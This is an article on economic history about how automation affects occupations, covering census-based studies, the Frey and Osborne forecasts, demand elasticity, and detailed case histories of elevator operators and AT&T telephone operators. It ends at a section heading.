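# Which human roles persist after automation, and what that implies for AI

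## How occupations are automated, and how often they disappear

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people used to do. Economists have argued about its effect on employment since the first textile factories. Some occupations vanished, while others grew for decades as machines took over most of the labour in them. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the argument because software now does clerical, creative and professional work that earlier machines could not do.

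### Tasks, occupations and outcomes

A task is one piece of work, such as counting out cash. An occupation is a bundle of tasks that one kind of worker does, and a machine rarely takes over the whole bundle at once. In partial automation, a machine takes over some of the tasks, as when automated teller machines handle cash and bank tellers do the rest of their job. In full automation, it takes over all of them, as the self-service elevator did with the work of elevator operators. An occupation can also end through obsolescence, without a machine taking over its tasks. Telegraph operators lost their work because customers stopped wanting telegrams.

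Work can also pass from one occupation to another. Until the 1980s, a graphic designer drew a page and sent it to a typesetter, who assembled it and sent it back for corrections. Desktop publishing software let designers assemble pages themselves, so typesetting jobs fell and design jobs rose.

Whatever the cause, an occupation under this kind of pressure disappears, survives in a niche, or changes form. It has disappeared when practically nobody earns a living from the work any more. It survives in a niche when a small market remains for work that machines now do for most buyers. An occupation that changes form keeps its place in the economy, with people doing the tasks that machines don't, and it may employ more people than before or far fewer. The boundaries between these outcomes are blurry. Atkinson and Wu (2017), in *False Alarmism*, a history of US occupations, note that a few expensive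 buildings still employ elevator operators, though most people would say that occupation has disappeared.

### What became of the occupations of 1950

In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016), James Bessen, who studies technology policy at Boston University School of Law, tried to count how often full automation happens. He took the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census and looked for each one in 2010. Census categories change, so he relied on a concordance from IPUMS, a University of Minnesota project that recodes old census returns into consistent categories. If an occupation had been renamed or merged into a broader category by 2010, he looked for the reason.

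Most of the 271 occupations still existed in some form. Many of the others disappeared because people no longer wanted the service (Bessen's example is the boardinghouse keeper), and some because a newer technology made the product obsolete, as with telegraph operators. Bessen could attribute only one disappearance largely to automation, that of the elevator operator. People kept riding elevators in great numbers, so falling demand cannot explain that loss. He writes that automation over those sixty years was extensive, but almost all of it was partial.

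The finding is sound as far as it goes, but the method sets a very high bar for counting an occupation as fully automated. An occupation can lose nearly all its workers and still count as surviving, because the test is whether the category exists, not how many people are in it. Telemarketers remain on the official list of US occupations, although their number fell by 51 percent, from about 342,000 in 2008 to 168,000 in 2018. Bessen's typesetters, whose work went to designers, do not count as a case of full automation either.

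Small occupations are even harder to see. IPUMS combines categories that become too small with others, and many trades never had their own category. Tens of thousands of boys and young men once set up pins in American bowling alleys, until the pin-setting machine of the 1940s made them unnecessary. That looks like full automation, but Bessen's tally doesn't include pinsetters, presumably because the census had put them in a broader category. More specific job titles often disappear. Atkinson and Wu cite the "sieve gyrator" of 1939, who crushed and sifted shellac for phonograph records. Bessen's tally also starts in 1950, so it leaves out occupations that machines had already eliminated.

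So one in 271 is a fair estimate of how often full automation eliminates an occupation large enough for the census to track, but it is a poor guide to a worker's chance of losing a job to a machine.

Atkinson and Wu, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that wants faster technological change, measured occupational turnover, or "churn", instead of survival. They used census data from 1850 to 2015, again recoded into consistent categories. For each decade, they calculated the difference between each occupation's growth and the growth of all employment, added up the absolute differences, and divided by the number of jobs at the start. Churn exceeded 50 percent per decade between 1850 and 1870, stayed above 25 percent from 1920 to 1980, and fell to 14 percent in the 2000s. The 6 percent figure for 2010 to 2015 covers only half a decade, so it is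 not comparable with the others. Much of the earlier churn came from farming, as settlers moved west to farm and later generations left for other work.

They also sorted gains and losses by cause, which they admit is a judgement call. Technology did not directly create more jobs than it eliminated in any decade from 1850 to 2010. Employment grew anyway, because higher productivity left people with more to spend, and most of that spending went to occupations that already existed, such as nurses and cashiers. This is consistent with Bessen's result. Occupations rarely disappear but often shrink, and new jobs tend to arise in different occupations from the ones that lost them.

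### The Frey and Osborne predictions

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), the most famous forecast in this field, estimated that 47 percent of US employment was in occupations at high risk of computerisation over "perhaps a decade or two".

They began with 70 occupations and, with a group of machine-learning researchers, labelled each one automatable or not. An occupation counted as automatable only if they judged that computer-controlled equipment of the day could do all its tasks, given enough data. They then described every occupation by nine ratings from a US Department of Labor database, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. A statistical classifier trained on the ratings and labels of the 70 occupations estimated the probability of computerisation for all 702 occupations in the data. They classed occupations above 0.7 as high risk.

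The classifier reproduced the hand labels well, scoring 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But that score measures only whether the labels were consistent with the ratings, so the labels could still be wrong. Bessen points out that 37 of the 70 occupations were labelled "automatable", including accountants, bank loan officers and couriers, and that none of the 37 had been fully automated by 2016. Three years is a short time to test a forecast for ten or twenty, but the labels were about the technology of 2013, so this does count against them.

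Frey and Osborne wrote that they were estimating which jobs machines could in principle take, not forecasting changes in the mix of occupations. Critics who treat their 47 percent figure as a prediction of job losses overlook that statement. But in the same paper, Frey and Osborne describe most transport workers and the bulk of office support staff as "likely to be substituted by computer capital", so they are partly responsible for the misreading.

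Later checks found that the scores were weakly related to job loss. ITIF's *Oops* (2022) compared them with employment from 2013 to 2021 and found a correlation of only 0.26 between risk and job loss. Insurance underwriters, near the top of the risk ranking, grew by 16.4 percent, while recreational therapists, near the bottom, shrank by 8.9 percent. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, looked at 70 occupations between 2019 and 2024. Average employment fell by 3 percent in the high-risk group and 6 percent in the moderate-risk group, and rose by 8 percent in the low-risk group. These averages give every occupation equal weight, regardless of size. Without fashion models, whose employment rose by 131 percent, the high-risk group's average fall is about 6 percent. The period also includes the pandemic.

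Of the 669 occupations that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) could follow from 1999 to 2018, about 15 percent, holding 9 percent of the jobs, shrank by at least a quarter per decade. Only 21, with 1 percent of the jobs, shrank by at least half per decade. An occupation that loses a quarter of its workers every decade will be 44 percent smaller after twenty years, which is close to what people took Frey and Osborne to predict for the whole workforce.

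In 2013, Frey and Osborne rated occupations as low-risk if they required creativity, social skill or dexterity in cluttered places, because they expected machines to struggle with these for a decade or two. Broady and colleagues argue that robotics and generative AI have since narrowed the gap between machines and people in all three. If so, the forecast's low-risk scores are now less reliable than its high-risk ones.

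### Why automation can add jobs

The number of workers an industry needs equals its output multiplied by the labour required per unit. Automation cuts the labour per unit, so whether jobs fall depends on what happens to output.

Weaving is the standard example. Bessen reports that during the nineteenth century, machines removed 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weaving jobs rose. If 1,000 weavers made a million yards a year before the change, 20 could make the same amount afterwards. To keep all 1,000 employed, the mills would have to sell 50 million yards, so jobs grow only if output rises more than fiftyfold.

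Sales did grow that much. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, estimates that US cotton cloth consumption grew a hundredfold over the century, while output per worker across cotton textiles as a whole rose nearly thirtyfold. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a bit more than three times the labour. Mill jobs may have grown by a different amount, because imports and home weaving also supplied American consumers.

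Output rose because cloth became cheap. The price elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. In Bessen's model, competition forces the price down in step with labour costs, so a one percent gain in output per worker lowers the price by one percent. Sales then rise by ε percent while the labour per unit falls by one percent, so employment changes by ε − 1 percent. Jobs grow if ε is above 1 and shrink if it is below. Small differences in ε compound over a fiftyfold gain in productivity, so a constant elasticity of 1.2 would roughly double employment, and one of 0.8 would more than halve it.

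Bessen estimated the elasticity for three US industries near the beginning and the end of their histories. He calls the estimates very rough. The last column applies the ε − 1 rule to these estimates.

| Industry | Year | Price elasticity | Change in jobs per 1% rise in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 1810 | 2.13 | +1.13% |
| Cotton cloth | 1995 | 0.02 | −0.98% |
| Steel | 1860 | 3.49 | +2.49% |
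| Steel | 1982 | 0.16 | −0.84% |
| Cars | 1910 | 6.77 | +5.77% |
| Cars | 2007 | 0.15 | −0.85% |

Demand becomes less elastic as people's wants are met. Bessen's *Automation and jobs* gives the example of cloth. In the early nineteenth century the average adult had one set of clothing, so cheaper cloth met a large unmet need. By the middle of the twentieth century most people had full closets, and when the price fell further they bought only a little more cloth, for things like curtains.

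A small example shows how this turns growth into decline. Suppose the possible uses of cloth are worth between 0 and 100 dollars, spread evenly, and people buy cloth for every use worth more than the price. At 80 dollars they buy for a fifth of the uses, at 50 for half, and at 10 for nine tenths. Since the whole price goes to wages in this model, employment is proportional to price times quantity, which is 16, 25 and 9 at those prices. As productivity improves and the price falls, jobs increase until the price reaches 50 dollars and then decrease. Bessen proves that the same reversal occurs for several other common distributions of value. American producers of woven cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though some of the later losses were due to trade.

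His model fits the three industries closely, but long series that trend in one direction are easy to fit, and all three industries make physical goods. Demand for some other things takes much longer to satisfy. Forked Lightning's *To predict the future of work with AI, study the past* points out that US health spending rose from 5 percent of national income in 1960 to more than 17 percent, and health care keeps adding jobs.

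Under full automation, making more units takes no extra labour, so higher sales create no jobs. Bessen says that demand no longer matters for employment once machines replace people completely. He limits his framework to the next ten or twenty years for that reason, and because markets that respond strongly today may be saturated by then. Any argument about advanced AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all economically useful tasks at least as well as people, has to start from that limit.

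### Headcount, share and pay

Headcount is the easiest measure to find, but it can mislead on its own. An occupational history should also give workforce share and pay where records exist, because the three can move in different directions. According to Atkinson and Wu, US farm employment grew by 14 percent between 1880 and 1900, while farming's share of all jobs fell by 13 percent. The number of American schoolteachers rose by 39 percent between 1980 and 2015, but teachers remained about 3 percent of the workforce.

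Average pay in an occupation can rise while employment falls. In the Chicago Fed comparison, the high-risk occupations lost workers but had the fastest wage growth, 26 percent before adjusting for inflation. Broady and colleagues suggest that the workers who remained may have been the more experienced ones, which would raise average pay even if nobody got a raise.

The real wages of Britain's handloom weavers, whom the power loom replaced, more than halved between 1806 and 1820, according to Acemoglu and Johnson (2024). MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026) reports that their wages eventually fell by about three quarters from their peak and then declined further, while hundreds of thousands of weavers stayed in the trade. Some appear to have turned down better-paid factory work because of the conditions and the loss of control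 over their day.

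## Elevator operators

Elevator operators, the one clear case of full automation in Bessen's census count, took a long time to disappear. Inventors patented push-button controls from 1886, yet New York still had about 35,000 operators in 1950. For most of the time before the 1950s, nobody had built an elevator that could serve a busy building without an operator. Passengers' fear of riding alone, the popular explanation, did keep some operators in work for a few years in the 1950s.

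### The operator's tasks

In early elevators, the operator started and stopped the car by hand, leveled it with the floor by eye, and opened and closed the doors. A panel called an annunciator showed where people were waiting, and the operator stopped for them unless the car was full. In department stores, operators also called out what each floor sold. Many large buildings had a "starter" who sent the cars off from the lobby at intervals.

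Operators in apartment houses often did a good deal more than run the elevator. In *Katz 737 Corp. v. Weaver*, a New York judge, Aurelio (1957), listed the duties of the elevator man and lobby attendant in one Park Avenue building, which included running the switchboard, announcing guests, sorting the mail and helping tenants with their luggage.

The table gives rough dates for the end of each task.

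| Task | What took over from the operator | When |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the stop | Floor buttons with automatic stopping | 1890s |
| Bringing the car level with the floor | Micro-levelling | Early 1920s |
| Picking up other passengers on the way | Collective control | Mid-1920s |
| Working the doors | Power doors that reverse when someone is in the way | Early 1950s |
| Spacing the cars and coping with crowds | Automatic dispatch | Early 1950s |
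| Watching over passengers | Doormen, lobby attendants, cameras | 1950s and 1960s |

### From push buttons to automatic dispatch

The architectural historian Lee Gray traced these inventions in *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a series in the trade magazine *Elevator World*. In one of the earliest, patented in 1886, the Boston engineer John Clark put up and down buttons in the car. The rider had to hold the button for the whole trip and release it at the right moment, so stopping at the floor was still a manual skill. Andrew Coyle's 1891 design needed only one push. It had a button in the car for each floor and a call button at each landing. A switch under the car floor disabled the landing buttons while anyone was aboard, so that nobody outside could take control of the car. The car could therefore serve only one passenger or party at a time.

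By 1902 the manufacturer Otis was selling a push-button elevator for homes, with a brochure that promised a child could work it safely and pictured girls pressing the buttons. The Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, tested one that year. Elevator World recounts that the institute's committee thought an elevator in a busy public building was the simpler engineering problem, because the traffic justified paying an attendant, who could use judgement when something unexpected happened. A machine for unskilled riders had to allow for every combination of events in advance. An attendant also cost little per ride in an office tower but a lot per ride in a house, so the incentive to do without one was strongest in buildings with little traffic.

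Gray breaks a trip in one of these early cars into eight steps. The passenger called the car, opened the shaft and car doors, got in, closed the doors, pressed a floor button, opened the doors on arrival, got out, and closed the doors again. Safety contacts kept the car from moving while a door was open, so a passenger who left one open could strand everyone else. This would have made the cars unworkable during the morning rush. They also stopped level with the floor only at fairly low speeds, which ruled them out for tall buildings.

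Micro-levelling solved the speed problem in the early 1920s. As the car neared a landing, the main motor cut out and a second, slower motor brought it level. The next problem was serving several people at once. In 1925 three Otis engineers, David Lindquist, Edward Dunn and David Larson, applied for patents on what became known as collective control, which registered every call and stopped the car at those floors in order, first in one direction and then in the other. If a passenger rode down from the eighth floor and people on the fifth and third had pressed "down", the car collected them on the way. Where several cars ran side by side, only one stopped for each call.

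Otis designed collective control for use with or without an operator. In the attended version, according to Elevator World, the operator did little more than press floor buttons for passengers, work the doors and start the car. Otis also designed a version for department stores in which the car stopped at every floor automatically, while the operator still worked the doors and made the announcements.

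Some buildings used a compromise called dual control. A switch in the car changed it from push-button to attended operation, and the owner employed one part-time operator for the morning, noon and evening rushes. Passengers ran the elevator themselves the rest of the day. The arrangement was common enough for New York City's building code to define it in *Article 14. Elevators* (1938). Because the same tenants rode without an operator between rushes, crowding, rather than fear, explains the operator's hours.

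Crowds were also why large office buildings kept full-time operators after the controls had taken over the driving. Papers Past's *Elevator Traffic Jams*, a New York Times report that a New Zealand newspaper reprinted in 1927, describes operators who only pressed a button for the floor each passenger called out. The car then stopped level with the floor by itself, and compressed air opened the doors. Building managers plotted people's movements on graphs, and one Manhattan building ran seven different elevator schedules a day. In another, a dispatcher directed all the cars using a board of lights that showed where each one was.

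Doors were one of two remaining obstacles. Power doors existed by the mid-1920s, but the passenger-operated elevators did not have them. Gray found no stated reason and suspects that the doors were too crude to be safe without somebody watching. Later doors had rubber edges that reversed them on contact, or light beams that reversed them before contact. By 1960 an Otis advertisement in The Hong Kong & Far East Builder presented both as standard equipment.

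The other obstacle was dispatch, which Otis addressed in 1950. Time's *Goods & Services* reported on its new system in an insurance company's building in Evanston, Illinois, which Otis said made self-service practical in busy offices for the first time. The system favoured up trips in the morning and down trips at quitting time, and cost only 2½ percent more to install than ordinary attended cars. According to the Southeastern Architectural Archive (2011), the first new office building with such elevators, which were meant to save on staff, was Atlantic Refining's in Dallas, a few months ahead of one in New Orleans.

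Joshua Shirley, a construction supervisor at Otis, wrote in a 1950 patent application that operatorless cars were "not practical" in offices with heavy traffic. He proposed moving the operators to a console in the lobby, where they would watch the cars on closed-circuit television, ask passengers for their floors and press the buttons remotely. Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design*, also by Gray, describes several other attempts to replace an operator's judgement about crowds. An operator could see when a car was full, but sensors that weighed the passengers were a poor substitute because people's weights vary so much. In 1953 the Chicago engineer Charles Lerch applied for a patent on a floor of sprung panels that measured how much standing room was left. He also invented a sign that flashed "OUT" to tell people in the hall to let others off first. Operators interviewed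 by a Philadelphia reporter in 1952 expected it to be many years before automatic elevators replaced them.

### Were passengers afraid?

*Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism* (Henn, 2015), a US public radio report, gives the popular account. In this account, the driverless elevator appeared in 1900, but people hated it and walked out when they saw no operator. After a strike by operators brought New York to a standstill in 1945, building owners demanded a change, and the industry won the public over with reassuring advertisements and a recorded voice. Henn added that Google's designers were studying the episode for their self-driving cars.

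The best evidence for this account comes from the 1950s. In the summer of 1954, Westinghouse fitted a recorded voice to one of the ten automatic elevators in New York's new National Distillers Building. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* quotes a New Yorker reporter who tried it. Recordings asked passengers to press a floor button and told anyone holding the door to let go. If somebody pressed the red emergency button, another recording explained why the car had stopped and how to restart it. Otis introduced a rival system in 1955, with messages stored on a magnetic drum.

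The New Yorker described the recorded voice as a temporary aid for a public that was still "leery" of self-service. Owners were installing automatic elevators in large new buildings and paying operators to run them until tenants were ready to press the buttons themselves. They would then dismiss the operators and switch off the voices. The machinery could do everything these operators did, so they kept their jobs only because owners believed tenants did not yet trust the automatic cars. Other magazines presented the recordings as a cure for confusion more than for fear, which is plausible for people who had never had to work an elevator. Gray reports no measurement of whether the voices helped. Henn infers that they did from the fact that riders got used to automatic cars.

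The evidence from before 1950 fits the fear explanation much less well. Families bought push-button elevators for their homes around 1900, and the pictures of girls at the buttons appeared four decades before the strike that supposedly prompted such advertising. The Cooperator's *Elevator Repair and Replacement* notes that construction of apartment houses with elevators grew dramatically when New York City allowed self-service elevators in them in the 1920s. Builders would hardly have installed these elevators if tenants refused to use them. An architecture magazine promoting the new equipment argued in 1926 that machines gave tenants better service because operators loafed in the hallways and forgot to stop.

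Fear could still have mattered indirectly, if manufacturers put less work into unattended doors and dispatch because they expected office tenants to refuse them. That is hard to rule out, but in 1926 Otis advertised push-button control as "safer and surer than human hands and heads". The slump in construction is a likelier cause of delay. A new kind of elevator is cheapest to install in a new building, and the New Orleans building of 1950 ended two decades in which hardly any commercial offices had gone up in the city.

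### The strike of September 1945

The strike was as large as the popular account suggests. On 24 September, during the morning rush hour, 11,000 elevator operators and maintenance workers walked out of 975 Manhattan office buildings, according to *Liftmen Strike* (1945), a report from New York in New Zealand's Timaru Herald. They included the staff of the Empire State Building, which had 72 elevators. By the second day the strike had reached 2,000 buildings and left about 250,000 clothing workers idle, and the Timaru Herald's *Commercial Life Paralysed* (1945) called the garment district a ghost town.

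In *Working Class New York*, the historian Joshua Freeman puts the final number of strikers at 15,000, including doormen, porters and firemen, and the number of people kept from work at more than 1.5 million. Federal tax collections fell by $8 million a day, and the economy lost an estimated $100 million. Henn gives the $100 million as lost taxes, which cannot be right, since even seven days at that rate make $56 million. The dispute was over a contract that a War Labor Board panel had recommended and the building owners had rejected. After federal and city officials failed to settle it, Governor Thomas Dewey got both sides to accept an arbitrator, whose terms favoured the strikers.

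The lack of elevator service was only part of the reason the city stopped. Garment workers stayed out because of what Freeman calls an "unwritten law" against crossing picket lines. Parziale's (2021) master's thesis on the strike also attributes its force to the solidarity of other workers. With automatic elevators, executives could have reached their desks, but garment workers still would not have crossed a picket line of porters and doormen.

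The timing of the strike makes it a doubtful explanation for automation. New York had seen elevator strikes before. One in March 1936 lasted 15 days, according to Time, and the Dominion's *Skyscraper Liftmen on Strike* (1943) reported a stoppage that affected 27,000 workers at Radio City. Owners had good reason to replace their operators after those strikes too, but they kept them. After 1945, the pioneering office installations were in Dallas, New Orleans and Evanston, and in 1953 manufacturers named Chicago as the national leader. New York, where the strike happened, still had its 35,000 operators five years after it. The strike, and the better pay that ended it, probably made owners keener to buy automatic elevators once they could, but there is little sign that it made the elevators possible.

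### Protection and the law

When automatic cars spread, the unions argued that operators kept passengers safe. In 1953 Martin Dwyer, president of a Chicago local with 4,000 operators and starters, took this case to tenants. Pessimists Archive's *Chicago Union Opens Drive Against Automatic Elevators* (1953) reproduces a press report of the campaign. Dwyer said operators could have prevented robberies, assaults and even murders in apartment houses, and pointed out that they carried badges and had certain police powers. He also told tenants their rents would not fall.

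New York's courts accepted a version of this argument. Under rent control, a landlord who cut an essential service had to cut the rent. In 1953 a landlord on West End Avenue wanted to automate the only elevator in a 91-apartment building, and the State Rent Commission agreed only if he provided a lobby attendant around the clock or accepted lower rents. In *Jerlan Holding Corp. v. McGoldrick*, the appeal court upheld the condition. The judge, Breitel, reasoned that operators had discouraged intruders and helped old, young and infirm tenants, and that this was an essential service even though it was incidental to running the elevator. He called it immaterial that the landlord might lose the economic benefit of converting. The landlord would have saved little on wages, since staffing a lobby day and night requires as many shifts as staffing one elevator.

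Four years later Aurelio upheld a similar order for the Park Avenue building, which had to employ a lobby attendant as well as its doorman. He struck out another condition, floor indicators costing almost $4,000, as unrelated to the conversion. The rulings applied to rent-controlled homes and depended on the size and character of the building, so they did not protect operators in offices. Where they applied, they preserved the task of keeping watch but not the operator's occupation. Lobby staff took over that task when machines took over the driving, so even this standard example of full automation was not quite complete.

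Building codes required operators but relaxed the requirement once a machine could do the job. The New York City Administrative Code's *Section 27-1005* requires a trained adult operator for every power-driven passenger elevator except automatic ones. The code's *Article 1* requires buildings of 75 feet or more to have someone available at all times who can run an elevator for the fire department, but waives this for buildings up to 150 feet whose automatic elevators have a special key switch. Even taller buildings need only one competent person, not one for every car. In 1951, the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 137* still required operators in the state's largest cities to pass an examination and hold a licence. New York's early refusal to allow self-service elevators in apartment houses may have delayed automation more than any other law, but the city dropped it in the 1920s.

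### The end of the occupation

The number of elevator operators in New York fell from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000 in 1963, a loss of about 9 percent a year. The two counts come from Thomas Shortman, president of the building workers' union, as cited in Realtime1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963), which summarizes a news report of the time. Shortman expected the occupation to disappear from the city within another decade.

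Conversion was slow partly because it was expensive. An automatic system added 2½ percent to the cost of new elevators, but replacing working ones meant paying for the whole installation. The Empire State Building planned to spend $2 million on 58 automatic elevators by the end of 1965 and to dismiss 65 of its 100 operators. Management expected to recover the money within five years, which implies saving at least $6,150 a year per job removed. In 1927 an Otis employee had put the cost of four apartment-house operators at about $4,000 a year, or $1,000 each. The later figure may include other savings, but the gap is much wider than inflation alone would produce. Higher pay made it worthwhile to replace elevators that still worked.

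Riders in 1963 had a new fear of each other. Some young women would not board an elevator until half a dozen people were in it. Police had no figures showing that crime had risen with automatic elevators, but some newer buildings put cameras in the cars for the doorman to watch. The New York City Building Code has a provision for mirrors that let people see whether anyone is inside before they enter. Dwyer had been right that passengers valued protection, but few building owners paid for an operator in every car to provide it.

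A few operators remain. A 2017 New York Times survey found 53 buildings in the city with manual passenger elevators, and there were probably dozens more, according to Neatorama's *Riding a Time Capsule to Apartment 8G* (2017). Officials at the operators' union knew of only one or two. Sentiment is a large part of the reason these elevators survive, though workshops now have to make the replacement parts by hand. Cost can also favour keeping a manual elevator. Coneybeare's *One of the City's Oldest Manual Elevators Saved From Replacement* describes a Riverside Drive co-op where the doorman runs the elevator, and where the board upgraded it as a simple financial decision. Design Observer (2018) suggests that the manual elevator has become a luxury service, and mentions operators in a Chelsea building who see young women safely to their doors when they come home drunk.

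Elsewhere the job has become mostly hospitality or security. Attendants at Churchill Downs, the Kentucky Derby racecourse, give directions and discreetly check wristbands, according to Elevator World's *The Same as It Was*. People protested when New York's transit authority announced plans to reassign two dozen operators from five of its deepest subway stations.

Affection for elevator operators has not always been enough to save their work. In May 2025 operators in Chicago's Fine Arts Building were still running cars that probably date from 1898. In *The Last Human-Operated Elevators in Chicago*, Goodwin (2025) quoted the managing artistic director of the building's theatre on the value of the human contact. A violinist with a ninth-floor studio told Chicago magazine's *The Waning Days of the Manual Elevators* that the operators held the community together. By then the building was converting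 the first of its three elevators, and management was talking to the union about new jobs for the three full-time operators.

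## Telephone operators

The history of the elevator doesn't cover what happened to the thousands of operators who lost their jobs, but the economists Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied this question for telephone operators in *Answering the Call of Automation*. They followed American women through the census while AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephones, replaced its operators with dial equipment one city at a time. In a companion study, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2021), they explain why the company took until 1978 to finish.

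### Connecting calls by hand

Every telephone line ran to a switchboard at a local exchange, which typically served up to 10,000 subscribers. A light on the board showed that someone wanted to make a call. An operator asked for the number and joined the two lines by plugging a wire into the board. If the other line belonged to a different exchange, the first operator passed the call to a second, who rang the number and completed the connection. The first operator also timed the call and wrote the billing ticket. At busy times, the first operator handled 200 to 300 calls an hour and the second handled 800 to 1,000.

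A network of N subscribers has N(N − 1)/2 possible connections. A town with 1,000 subscribers has about half a million, and a city with 45,000 has more than a billion. In a small town one operator could complete a local call at a single board. In a city most calls needed two or more operators, who had more exchange names to learn and more positions on the board to reach. Labour per call therefore rose as the network grew.

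Feigenbaum and Gross model the cost of manual switching as proportional to the square of the number of subscribers. This probably overstates the cost, because people don't call everyone they could. Between 1902 and 1937 the number of American telephones grew about tenfold, but calls grew sixfold and the industry's workforce fivefold. Dial equipment had already replaced many operators by 1937, though, so manual switching alone would have needed a larger workforce.

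AT&T was also running short of recruits. It wanted young women with good eyesight, a pleasing voice and an even temper who lived at home or with close relatives, and it hired no Black operators until after 1940. Up to 40 percent of its operators left every year. According to one warning from 1930, the company would soon need most of the young women in American cities if it kept growing at the same rate.

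### The changeover to dial

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented an automatic switch in 1889, supposedly because the local operator was married to a competitor and was diverting his calls. In the system that developed from it, each turn of a telephone's dial sent electrical pulses to the exchange. The pulses moved a series of selectors until they completed a circuit to the number dialled.

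AT&T began testing automatic equipment in 1902 and found it no cheaper or better than operators. In 1917 its engineers recommended it for local calls in large cities, where they expected it to cut the number of operators by up to 80 percent. The company installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. Each exchange needed two or three years of preparation, but the changeover took a few minutes, as workers cut the wires to the switchboard and connected them to the machines. Dial service covered 32 percent of AT&T's telephones by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940.

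Feigenbaum and Gross compiled census counts that show how the occupation changed nationally. The third column is the total multiplied by the share they report.

| Year | Operators in the telephone industry | Of whom white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 | Switchboard operators in other industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 73,000 | 52,000 | 2,400 |
| 1920 | 135,000 | 92,000 | 5,700 |
| 1930 | 182,000 | 108,000 | 22,800 |
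| 1940 | 153,000 | 42,000 | 41,200 |

The telephone industry had more operators in 1940 than in 1920, even though more than half of AT&T's telephones no longer needed an operator for local calls. The network had kept growing, and hotels, hospitals and large firms had hired operators for their own switchboards. The number of young women working as operators in the telephone industry fell by about 60 percent in the 1930s, while the number of other operators in the industry rose by almost half. This is a precedent for the worry that AI will remove entry-level jobs first. But the Depression also cut hiring in the 1930s, so national totals cannot isolate the effect of dial telephones.

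### Comparing cities

To isolate it, Feigenbaum and Gross needed the date of each city's changeover, but AT&T had no complete list. They used a 1937 company document and read more than 26,000 pages of local newspapers, which nearly always reported the changeover because subscribers had to know when to start dialling. Their data cover 2,922 cities, 332 of which had their first changeover by the April 1940 census.

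They mostly analyzed cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, because these usually switched to dial all at once. Of these 2,845 cities, 261 had a changeover. They compared the change in young women's work between censuses in each of the 261 with the change over the same years in cities still without dial. The comparison fails if AT&T chose cities where women's work was about to change anyway. City size was by far the best predictor of a changeover, so they allowed for different trends in cities of different sizes. Before the changeovers, employment had moved in parallel in the two groups. The timing was also partly accidental. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in 1924, but Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not get it until 1939.

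After a changeover, the number of young white American-born women working as operators fell immediately and permanently by 50 to 80 percent. This removed nearly 2 percent of that group's jobs in the city. Because turnover was so high, many more than 2 percent of them would have held those jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that nearly 14 percent of white American-born women born around 1900 were telephone operators at some point between 1910 and 1940.

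### Newcomers and existing operators

The changeover affected women who had not yet started work very differently from women who were already operators. Existing operators were hard to trace because most women changed their surnames when they married, so the usual methods of matching census records missed them. Feigenbaum and Gross traced about 27,000 operators from one census to the next using FamilySearch, a genealogy site where people link their own ancestors' records. They compared these operators with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

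| | Young women in later censuses | Women who were operators before the changeover, up to ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of having a job | No measurable change | 4 points lower, and about 7 points lower for those over 25 |
| Operator work | 50 to 80 percent fewer operators | 8 points less likely to be an operator |
| Other work | Secretarial jobs up 0.5 points and restaurant jobs up 0.8 points, as shares of the group's employment | Other telephone-industry jobs up 1 point |
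| Typical pay in the occupations they held | 1 percent lower | About 5 percent lower |

The census didn't record wages until 1940, so the pay figures show what each occupation typically paid women in that year, not what these women earned.

The finding of "no measurable change" for the newcomers is also slightly weaker than it sounds. The lost operator jobs amounted to 0.66 percent of all young women in the group, whether or not they worked. The estimated change in their employment was close to zero, but the margin of error makes a net loss of all those jobs unlikely, not impossible. Growth in other occupations makes it more convincing that other jobs replaced the lost ones. If nothing had replaced them, the secretarial share of the remaining jobs would have risen by about 0.2 percentage points and the restaurant share by less than 0.1, because the total was smaller. Both rose much more than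 that. Women under 21 ended up in restaurants most often, and their occupations paid about 2 percent less.

Existing operators did worse for two reasons. Most cities had only one telephone company, so an experienced operator could not take her skill to a competitor, though some moved to other cities. Operating was also one of the few jobs of the time that a woman could make into a career, and women over 25 had often done so. A 1933 report by the US Women's Bureau, which Feigenbaum and Gross cite, surveyed 78 displaced operators a year after they lost their jobs. The telephone company had rehired 18. Another 33 had found work in other industries, often after a period of unemployment and at lower pay, and the remaining 27 were in neither group.

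Whether an occupation survives is a poor guide to how its workers fare. Telephone operators pass Bessen's test of survival because the occupation still exists, and there were more operators in 1940 than in 1920. Yet many of the women who held these jobs lost them and did not recover within a decade. The next generation of young women permanently lost a common first job, but as a group they were about as likely to be working as young women had been before.

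### Where the replacement jobs came from

Feigenbaum and Gross found that most of the growth in secretarial work was in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. They suggest that doctors and lawyers, for instance, may have wanted stenographers all along but had to compete with the telephone company for young women. This explanation is weaker for restaurants, where jobs grew without a similar spread into new industries. Cheaper telephone service did not create the new jobs. AT&T often raised its rates after a changeover, and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone per year. Wages in the replacement occupations did not visibly fall, although the data cannot rule out a change of up to 10 percent either way.

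The replacement jobs did not appear everywhere. In the cities hit hardest by the first years of the Depression, young women's employment fell after a changeover, and it fell more where the slump was deeper. Employers with few customers had little reason to find new uses for spare workers. Cities that depended on manufacturing also did worse, probably because factories mostly hired men and there were fewer office jobs for young women.

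Even in the successful cities, the circumstances were favourable. Office work was expanding quickly across the country, and machines could not yet take over typing or waiting on tables. The women concerned could also get jobs that employers refused to give Black women. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that these women had pushed other groups out of those jobs.

### Why AT&T took until 1978

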